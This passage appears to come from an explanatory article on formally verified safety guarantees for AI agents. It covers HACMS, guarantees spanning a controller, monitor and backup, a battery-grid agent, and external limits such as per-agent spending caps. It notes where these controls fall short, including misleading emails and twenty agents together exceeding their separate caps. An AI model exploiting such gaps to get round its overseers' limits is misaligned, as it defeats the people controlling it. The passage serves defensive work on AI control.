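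Cybersecurity suits formal methods better than open-ended physical or social tasks because the rules of a computer program are already written down. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The revised plan still includes physical systems in which one guarantee covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit.

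### Narrow uses and unrestricted agents

Engineers can check all six conditions for some narrow uses, such as an agent that charges and discharges batteries on a power grid. Limits on voltage, temperature and charge define its failure set, and sensors can measure all three. Equipment ratings bound the effect of each command. Disconnecting the batteries can serve as the fallback if the grid has enough reserve. A separate controller can enforce the limits, and the grid operator can refuse to connect a system without them. If the agent may also negotiate prices by email, these checks don't cover misleading messages or competitors' reactions.

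A filter can still enforce a single checkable limit on an otherwise unrestricted agent. A bank can block any payment that would take the agent's spending above $500 a day, whatever the agent is planning. Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar limits, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time. These limits don't require a model of everything the agent might do, but each covers only the harm it was designed to prevent. Limits on separate agents may also need to be coordinated. Twenty agents with separate $500 limits could together spend $10,000 a day, just as separate shields cannot stop six furnaces from overloading a shared power supply.
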